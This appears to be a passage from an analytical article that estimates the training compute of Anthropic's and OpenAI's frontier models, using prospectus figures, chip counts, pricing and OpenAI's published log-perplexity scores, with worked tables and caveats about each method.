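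Prices also change for reasons unrelated to model size. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, and Mythos 5 cost $10 a few months later. Anthropic probably had more suitable hardware by then or was willing to accept less profit on each token, which is more likely than the model having shrunk by 60%.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

The best new evidence on Anthropic's computing is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It covers money, not operations. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, almost four times as much as in the same months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated how much of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, by subtracting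 the cost of serving customers and an upper estimate for free users:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Anthropic's 85% margin in the first half of 2026, shown in the last row, is within the 83–89% that the forum post calculated, which gives some support to the post's estimate of serving costs. But the margin covers all of Anthropic's models and subscriptions, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out only in June. A year earlier the margin was 12%. Someone using the price method who had assumed 85% then would have underestimated a model's size by a factor of almost six.

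Anthropic also writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company in that position can charge what customers will pay, so its prices may be far above its costs. Later price cuts are also hard to interpret. In September Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through both lower prices and better efficiency, and that it had kept its margins.

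The spending figures allow a rough test of the 1.3e27 estimate. A run on 200,000 H100s for three months uses about 430 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $860 million at $2 per chip-hour. The table has no figure for the second half of 2025, when most of the run probably took place. If spending on research and training grew steadily between the two half-years shown, it was about $2.7 billion in that period, and Mythos would have accounted for about a third of it.

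That is a lot for one model, but possible. On the same assumption, Anthropic's research compute cost about $8.6 billion over the twelve months to June 2026. The $860 million is 10% of that, and Denain and Wu found that final runs took 10–23% of research compute at other companies. At 10%, Mythos alone would have used Anthropic's whole budget for final runs, while at 23% it would have used a bit less than half, leaving the rest for that year's Opus and Sonnet models. The budget is consistent with 200,000 chips for three months, but it can't be used to work out how many operations those chips did, and the estimates of 6e26 and 1.3e27 differ on that number.

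A dollar buys different amounts of computation on different types of chip, so an exact conversion from dollars to compute would require Anthropic's mix of chips, which the company doesn't disclose. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and treats them as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware found no percentages for each type, no figure in gigawatts, and no account of how Anthropic divides the chips between training, research and customers.

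Most of the money Anthropic has committed will pay for later models. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported that it scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of general capability, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They published the score without an estimate of the compute behind the model.

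## OpenAI's training runs from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published no training compute figure for any flagship model from GPT-4 onwards, but its staff and suppliers have discussed chips, sites and costs often enough for outsiders to follow its training runs from one model to the next. The evidence is uneven, with leaked hardware details for GPT-4, test scores for GPT-4o, and little more than a chip count for GPT-6 Astra.

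| Model | Release | Hardware | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 25,000 A100s for 90–100 days (leaked) | 2.1e25 FLOP |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | unknown | 3.8e25 FLOP, from test scores |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | several clusters, at most 100,000 GPUs | 6.4e25 FLOP from test scores, but probably about 2e26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | at most 100,000 GPUs | no figure, probably less than GPT-4.5 |
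| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GB200 systems in Abilene, Texas | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | about 8e26 FLOP, but 3e26 to 2e27 is possible |

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that SemiAnalysis, working from leaked data, put GPT-4's training at around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's BF16 speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, those chips could have done at most 6.1e25 to 6.7e25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of 31–35%, close to what Meta got with Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek with V3. Epoch's estimate also relies on second-hand reports about the hardware, possibly the same ones, so this is not independent confirmation.

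OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, seven months before releasing it, according to Greg Brockman in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Epoch's trend uses release dates, so it places GPT-4 seven months after training ended. At 4.5x a year, training compute grows by a factor of 2.4 in seven months.

Epoch AI used benchmark imputation to estimate the training compute of GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2e25 FLOP and GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP. The method's average error is 2.2x, which gives a range of 1.7e25 to 8.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4o. That range includes GPT-4's training compute, so OpenAI may not have increased compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

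Epoch gives no specific figure for the training compute of GPT-4.1 or the reasoning models o1 and o3. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It places GPT-4.1 above 1e25 FLOP because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and came out when OpenAI had more hardware. Better methods could also explain GPT-4.1's performance, so that performance is weak evidence of how much compute its training used.

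### The conflicting figures for GPT-4.5

Of the early models, GPT-4.5 has the most uncertain training compute because Epoch's figures for it conflict. Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives it 6.4e25, three times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch also treats it as much larger. The list's entry for Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, although the list gives Grok 3 seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5. In the set of 428 models that Epoch used to fit its trend, GPT-4.5 is above 1e26.

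In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI uses a cost of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining. In a footnote, it puts the cost of Grok 4's training at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5's to be "in a similar ballpark (but slightly lower)".

In a recorded conversation about pretraining GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and that the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". The team also said that OpenAI's convention was a hundredfold increase for each whole version number, so half a version means a tenfold increase. Ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.1e26 FLOP.

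The table converts each statement into chips and dollars, assuming H100s at 40% of BF16 peak, $2 per H100-hour and a 90-day run. In the last row, $450 million stands in for "slightly lower".

| Source of the figure | Training compute | H100-hours | H100s for 90 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list, from test scores | 6.4e25 FLOP | 45 million | 21,000 | $90 million |
| Epoch's $200 million | 1.4e26 FLOP | 100 million | 46,000 | $200 million |
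| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1e26 FLOP | 147 million | 68,000 | $295 million |
| Slightly below Grok 4's cost | 3.2e26 FLOP | 225 million | 104,000 | $450 million |

The estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP from test scores fits badly with OpenAI's account of training across several clusters. A run that size would have needed only about 21,000 H100s, roughly a quarter more than the 16,384 Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI had 100,000 at one site by September 2024. OpenAI is unlikely to have split a run across clusters for so few chips. Tootoonchian said the company had to change how its software tracked the state of the run, and that its system was at the edge of what the team could keep up with.

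The tenfold jump may refer to "effective compute", a measure developers sometimes use that counts improvements in methods as well as raw operations. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*, the first version of GPT-4.5's system card claimed to improve on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", and OpenAI later deleted the line. If that referred to training and accounted for the whole jump, raw compute need not have risen at all. But Tootoonchian said OpenAI used several clusters because it needed more compute, so at least part of the increase must have been in raw compute.

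The $450 million in the top row of the cost range would have paid for 100,000 H100s for 94 days at $2 an hour. That is possible, but it puts GPT-4.5 right at the limit of what it could have used, because Brockman said that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At the higher utilisation implied by Epoch's figures for Grok 4, the same chip-hours would produce about 4.6e26 FLOP.

Rumours about the model's size suggest that its training compute was near the middle of the range in the table. The Algorithmic Bridge mentions a guess of 1 trillion active parameters and 10–15 trillion in total. With 1 trillion active parameters, 6.4e25 FLOP would mean training on only 11 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Training compute of 2.1e26 FLOP would mean 35 trillion tokens, between the amounts Meta used for Maverick and Scout, and 4.6e26 FLOP would mean 77 trillion.

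GPT-4.5's price does not help in estimating its size. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is here*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which is 30 times and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Under the assumptions used earlier for Claude Mythos 5, with a gross margin of 85%, the $75 input price would imply 8 trillion active parameters, eight times the rumoured number. OpenAI may have served the model inefficiently, or priced it to discourage heavy use.

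Epoch's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute from test scores was probably too low because the model got less out of its compute than the models Epoch compared it with. It only modestly outscored GPT-4o on a multilingual knowledge test (85.1% to 81.5%) and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (38.0% to 30.7%). Its training data ended in October 2023, more than a year before its release. Epoch also had to extrapolate to estimate the compute of a model this large.

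The most likely figure is therefore about 2e26 FLOP, with 1e26 to 4e26 as a reasonable range. Rapha Gontijo Lopes, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that the company had "(probably) trained the largest model in the world". If he meant parameter count, his claim could be true even though Grok 3, released ten days earlier, probably used more compute.

Even a figure of 2e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5's training compute would exclude several "very large de-risking runs" that OpenAI's staff said came before the main one. They also said the chips performed far below plan early in the main run, when the projected finish was something like two years away, and that the date became realistic as engineers fixed the problems. Utilisation over the whole run may have been well below 40%.

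### GPT-5: a smaller run in a larger budget

Epoch thinks GPT-5 "very likely" used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch gives no compute figure for GPT-5. Its evidence that OpenAI chose this approach is indirect, and most of its article explains why OpenAI would have done so.

GPT-5 is almost certainly a much smaller model to run than GPT-4.5, and its price is one piece of evidence. In its discounted batch mode, GPT-5 cost $0.62 per million input tokens, less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's list price. The discount explains only a small part of that difference.

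A small model can still take a lot of compute to train if the developer uses enough data. One outside guess gives GPT-5 about 250 billion active parameters. At that size, training on 30 trillion tokens would take 4.5e25 FLOP. Matching GPT-4.5's training compute, if that was 2.1e26 FLOP, would take 140 trillion tokens, which could be possible if some of the text were repeated. One outside estimate is that gpt-oss-120b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published, was trained on 100 to 200 trillion tokens.

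Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published a chart of its base models' errors in predicting text. In thezvi's reading of the chart, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, while GPT-4.5 was clearly ahead of both. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months after GPT-5, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have had a much stronger base model. Prediction errors also depend on data and methods, but a company whose methods were improving would hardly have used more pretraining compute to get a worse result.

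Epoch's claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on how much GPT-4.5 used. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP, GPT-5 would have matched it by training on about 43 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Scout, before counting any reinforcement learning. The claim is much safer if GPT-4.5 was a larger run, as the evidence suggests.

GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher than GPT-4.5's. Using projections that The Information obtained, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing, including experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure includes $3 billion for training models and $2 billion for research chips, which Epoch calculates from $1 billion a year in depreciation by assuming that the chips last two years. Assuming four years would raise the 2024 total to $7 billion, still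 less than in 2025.

These are company-wide totals for calendar years, so they don't show what OpenAI spent on each model. Both totals include spending on other products, and the 2025 total also covers more than four months after GPT-5's release. Growth of 1.8x in the whole budget makes a larger development effort for GPT-5 likely but not certain.

### GPT-5.5 and the move to Abilene

From late 2025, statements by OpenAI and Nvidia describe the hardware more clearly. OpenAI's main new site is in Abilene, Texas, part of Stargate, its data centre programme with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia GB200 racks there in June and that early training had started. A GB200 system combines Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with its Grace processors, and a standard rack, the NVL72, links 72 GPUs. Each GPU does about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in BF16,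 2.5 times the rate of an H100.

OpenAI moved its training to these chips in stages. NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on both GB200 systems and older Hopper chips, which include the H100. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, entirely on GB200 systems.

GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said that the company had trained the model "at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas", on Oracle's cloud and GB200 systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) also reported that it was trained on Nvidia chips and that it responded as fast as GPT-5.4. Neither account gives the number of chips, the length of the run or the size of the model.

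OpenAI's statement also doesn't specify how much of the training took place at Abilene. In March 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI was training "what I think will be the best model in the world" there. He more likely meant GPT-5.5, which came out six weeks later, than GPT-6, although *GPT 6*, a running collection of statements about the latter, took him to mean GPT-6. If so, the work was probably reinforcement learning, because it came so late in the model's development.

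GPT-5.5 may have been pretrained somewhere other than Abilene. One outside test of the model's knowledge suggests that its main pretraining data ended in late 2024, about half a year before the first racks reached Abilene. OpenAI could have pretrained the model on H100s in 2025 and moved it to Abilene for post-training, or it could have waited and pretrained it on the new chips with older data.

The two possibilities lead to very different totals. Crusoe, the site's developer, designed each building for roughly 50,000 GB200 chips. One building doing reinforcement learning for two months, at the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed in their main text, would perform 3e25 to 1.3e26 FLOP, on top of the compute used for pretraining elsewhere. If OpenAI instead pretrained GPT-5.5 on 100,000 of these chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, pretraining alone would have taken 7.8e26 FLOP.

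GPT-5.5's price and its base model's test results favour the lower end. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4, which suggests a larger model. According to thezvi, its base model predicts text about as well as GPT-4.5's did. If OpenAI's methods improved in the year between them, GPT-5.5 should have needed less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 to reach the same result. Reinforcement learning could still have brought its total compute above GPT-4.5's.

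### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has said almost nothing about its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, beyond the hardware used to train it. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", but declined to discuss its architecture or other internal details. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained it on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs.

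PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) calls these 100,000 GPUs in the headline but 100,000 server racks in the body. The headline must be right, because 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw about 14 GW, more than the 10 GW that OpenAI originally planned for all of Stargate by 2029. Huang's number also agrees with Brockman's if it refers to GPUs.

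With 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of BF16 peak, the training compute is:

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 7,800,000 × 0.4 = 7.8e26 FLOP

If OpenAI trained in FP8 and still reached 40% of the chips' peak speed, the result doubles to 1.6e27. Outsiders know neither the length of the run nor its utilisation. The table shows how the total changes with both:

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
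|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of BF16 peak | 2.6e26 | 3.9e26 | 5.2e26 |
| 30% of BF16 peak | 3.9e26 | 5.8e26 | 7.8e26 |
| 40% of BF16 peak (20% of FP8) | 5.2e26 | 7.8e26 | 1.0e27 |
| 60% of BF16 peak (30% of FP8) | 7.8e26 | 1.2e27 | 1.6e27 |
| 80% of BF16 peak (40% of FP8) | 1.0e27 | 1.6e27 | 2.1e27 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest. The middle row is the best central estimate for pretraining, because Meta's FP8 run for Behemoth reached 39% of BF16 peak. OpenAI has had more than a year to learn how to use Blackwell chips and may do better than Meta, but the bottom row would require twice Behemoth's utilisation.

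Astra's release date only loosely limits how long the training run could have lasted. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 18 to 22 weeks after that cutoff, depending on when in April it fell. If pretraining began only after OpenAI had gathered all its data, a 90-day run would have left five to nine weeks for post-training and safety tests. OpenAI may also have started earlier and added the newest data along the way, in which case the cutoff is weak evidence of the run's length.

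Reinforcement learning would lower the total. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't give the compute used for each. If the 90 days were split equally between pretraining at 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be about 4.9e26 FLOP, almost the same as Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Brockman said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". Any of that used for testing and monitoring would not count as training compute.

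Other assumptions would raise the estimate. "More than 100,000" could mean 130,000, which would increase every figure in the table by 30%. Reinforcement learning could also have happened after the 90 days or on other chips. But 100,000 could equally be a peak that the cluster reached only near the end of the run, which would lower the estimate.

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Claude Mythos 5 has the same input price, so the price method gives the same compute range as before, 1.7e26 to 3.3e27 FLOP, which is even wider than the table's range. Astra is also far cheaper than GPT-4.5 was, although it very likely took more compute to train.

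### Did GPT-6 exceed GPT-4.5?

In September 2025, Epoch forecast that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected that OpenAI would have many more chips by then and that post-training would have grown so much that scaling it further would take a lot of compute.

Astra very probably used more training compute than GPT-4.5, as forecast. Every total in the table is above 2.1e26 FLOP, the most likely figure for GPT-4.5, and the central case is almost four times that figure. Even if GPT-4.5 took 4.6e26 FLOP, the most that Epoch's remark about cost supports, 12 of the 15 totals are higher.

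Comparing the clusters leads to the same conclusion without assuming a figure for GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI finished GPT-4.5 before it had GB200 racks at Abilene, so it almost certainly trained the model on at most 100,000 chips, all H100s or older. If so, Astra's cluster was at least 2.5 times as fast. At equal utilisation, it would have matched the compute of a 90-day GPT-4.5 run within 36 days.

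In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI attributed the rapid improvement of its base models in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. It did not say how much of the improvement came from compute.

Epoch did not foresee the series of GPT-5 releases that came before GPT-6. If "next flagship" means the next leading model after GPT-5, the forecast applies to one of those releases rather than GPT-6, and it is unknown whether the forecast was correct.

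OpenAI's version numbers no longer follow the old convention of a hundredfold increase in training compute per version. Under that convention, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1e29 FLOP. The central estimate for Astra is 37 times GPT-4's compute, which would make it about GPT-4.8.

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer in October 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Astra's pretraining would have reached that size if it lasted 120 days at 40% of BF16 peak, or 90 days at a little over 50%. In the central case, it fell about a fifth short.

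## What OpenAI's published prediction errors show about pretraining scale

Hardware reports narrow GPT-6 Astra's training compute only to an eightfold range, and OpenAI has given no compute figure for any of the GPT-5 models. In November 2026, however, it published a chart of the prediction errors of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a single test. OpenAI tested the base models, so the errors reflect only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that complicates estimates based on chips and training time. In the same post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to development based partly on this measure.

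### What a score of 0.91 means

The measure of prediction error is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would score 0.

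Suppose a model reads a line of code and gives the correct tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 95% | 0.05 |
| Common keyword | 80% | 0.22 |
| Function name used earlier in the file | 50% | 0.69 |
| New variable name | 7% | 2.66 |
| Average | | 0.91 |

GPT-4's score is the average, 0.91, and almost three quarters of it comes from the one token that was hard to guess. The geometric mean of the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the correct tokens is therefore e^(−0.91), or 40%. The inverse, about 2.5, is the perplexity, which means that GPT-4 was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

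Small differences in the score matter because they compound over a text. A model with a score of 0.76 gives the correct token a typical probability of 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. It therefore gives a 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

### The scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI tested its models on "a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code" (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*), meaning code it had kept out of the training data. The post's text gives a few scores as numbers. The other entries in the table come from thezvi, who compared the points on the chart, and from Microsoft, which compared one of its own models with GPT-5.6 Sol.

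| Base model | Release | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | clearly better than GPT-4, close to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.3 | February 2026 | start of the improvement |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 0.82 |
| Model that OpenAI set to work on open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 |
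| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | far better than GPT-5.2 |
| Internal model | unreleased | better than GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. thezvi concludes that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The prediction-error test doesn't measure that kind of progress. OpenAI points out that letting a model reason before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

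### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two connected straight lines to the scores by release date. The lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased internal model, so the steeper slope doesn't depend on it.

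The ratio of seven is less solid than the acceleration itself, because the slow early rate is an average over very uneven progress. GPT-4 scored 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, and the two models came out at most 15 months apart. At the early rate of 0.022 a year, that improvement would have taken more than three and a half years. OpenAI's base models had therefore improved quickly and then stalled before the acceleration.

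GPT-5.2 and the weaker models related to it also lower the early rate. If only record-setting models count, the comparison before 2026 is between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was probably no better than GPT-5.6 Sol (about 0.82), so the record improved by at most 0.09 in 23 months, or just under 0.05 a year. The rate after February 2026 is still more than three times that.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then scaled up quickly on chips it already had. gw guesses that the model that scored 0.76 was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the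 same pretraining. That would put it five to six months after GPT-5.5, which is enough time for a large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for omitting it. OpenAI's own explanation, long-term investments in research and compute, is similar. It credits only a smaller part of the acceleration to AI automating the work, though it adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

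If OpenAI was catching up in 2026, neither of METR's two slopes is a good estimate of the long-term rate. From GPT-4 to the model that scored 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's earlier slope and about a quarter of its later one.

### Why a score does not give a FLOP figure

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs to predict how much a model's error, or loss, will fall as they add compute. A simple version is:

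L = E + k × (q × C)^(−a)

L is the log-perplexity and C is the pretraining compute. The factor q measures how effective each operation is, given the developer's methods and data, so q × C is the effective compute. E is a lower limit on L, because some of the text is impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer gives a new variable. The constants k and a determine how quickly L approaches E.

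OpenAI says that it does not know the floor for its test data. It expects to reach scores of 0.68–0.70, so the floor is presumably below 0.68. The table shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-4's score of 0.91 and assumes for illustration that a is 0.15:

| Assumed floor | Score with 3x GPT-4's effective compute | Score with 10x | Effective compute needed for 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 4.9x |
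| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 10x |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 310x |

A score of 0.83 could mean three or ten times GPT-4's effective compute, depending on the floor. Those multiples correspond to the two main estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4e25 and 2.1e26 FLOP, so even an exact score for GPT-4.5 would not settle which estimate is right. The model with a score of 0.76 could have anywhere from five to several hundred times GPT-4's effective compute.

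Raw compute is then effective compute divided by the developer's efficiency, which is unknown for closed developers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how fast efficiency improves across the field. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8x efficiency gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3x, and Dario Amodei guessed about 4x.

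Applying those rates to OpenAI's scores gives an implausibly low estimate of GPT-5.2's pretraining compute. GPT-5.2 came out 33 months after GPT-4, and at 3x a year, efficiency would have improved 20-fold in that time. If GPT-5.2 needed only a twentieth of GPT-4's compute for a similar score, OpenAI pretrained it with about 1e24 FLOP. That is less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, though OpenAI has far more chips.

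One explanation is that developers don't aim for the lowest loss their compute allows. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer may train one on far more data than the best balance of size and data requires. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models can be as much as 100x overtrained in this sense. An overtrained model scores worse than a balanced one with the same training compute. GPT-5.2 may therefore have used at least as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and still scored about the same.

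The training data can change the score too. Patel and Han took the publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. With a budget of 1e19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year, which is slower than the other estimates. But GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as their largest runs, and they think data quality may matter less for large models.

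Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had trained on different data. The same problem affects OpenAI's chart, whose models also trained on different data. If OpenAI put more code into the later models' training data, those models would score better on its own code even with no additional compute. OpenAI acknowledges the problem when it explains that it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, their predictions of code are a poor guide to their general ability.

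### What the scores imply for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on the same test, although OpenAI had ten more months to improve its methods before releasing GPT-5.2. This comparison doesn't rely on the scaling law. It makes GPT-4.5 stand out as an unusually large run for its time, and it fits with OpenAI having returned to smaller models for the early GPT-5 releases.

The prediction errors are stronger evidence about the models' size than about their training compute, because a small model trained on an enormous amount of data can use more FLOP than a large one and still predict text less well. The errors don't rule out that GPT-5 matched GPT-4.5's compute by training a smaller model on more data, though that would have been an expensive way to get a base model only about as good as GPT-4's.

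GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5's score 14 months later. If efficiency improved 1.9x to 4x a year, OpenAI could have reached that score with a fifth to a half of GPT-4.5's compute, or roughly 4e25 to 1e26 FLOP. This estimate would be too low if OpenAI overtrained GPT-5.5 to make it cheaper to run.

The scores also don't show whether OpenAI chose to train smaller models or tried to train larger ones and failed. Epoch AI explained GPT-5's smaller size as a decision to concentrate on post-training, while gw believes that OpenAI was struggling with pretraining. Both explanations predict weak base models until late 2025. They differ on how OpenAI used its chips in those years, but failed runs leave no released model to test.

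### Tokenizers, a small sample and Microsoft's score

One objection is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it can often split the same text into fewer, longer ones. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the average error per token even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's average error per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96.

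thezvi raises the possibility that the chart does not correct for this. If it doesn't, OpenAI's base models improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the chart suggests, and the 2026 acceleration was less abrupt. The change wouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, which both came out after GPT-4o. For the same reason, it can't explain the improvement during 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

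According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. All the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the scores together. The sample would produce a false acceleration only if it suited the 2026 models better than the earlier ones, which could happen if the code was recent and used tools that were absent from the earlier models' training data.

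GPT-4.5's result is some evidence against this. Its training data ended in October 2023, and it still outscored GPT-5.2, whose data was probably much newer, so recent data was not enough to produce a good score. The company also reports that its models began solving open mathematics problems once it upgraded to a model that scored 0.76, which suggests that the improvement was real. But thezvi points out that everything about these models was improving at once, so the timing doesn't show that better prediction caused the mathematical results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove accuracy.

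Microsoft's MAI-2 base model provides a partial outside check. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI work, reported that it scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer. A similar result from another developer makes it less likely that scores in the low 0.80s on OpenAI's code come from a quirk of OpenAI's own training data. But it is only one score, and it doesn't test the slope of OpenAI's series.

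Companies with different tokenizers would need a measure that doesn't depend on how they split the text. Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the error into bits. If MAI-2's tokens averaged four bytes each, its score of 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. The companies would also need a shared test text, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's code is a special case.

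Neither change would reveal how much compute went into a model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would let outsiders estimate how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods and data.

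## Why developers moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning

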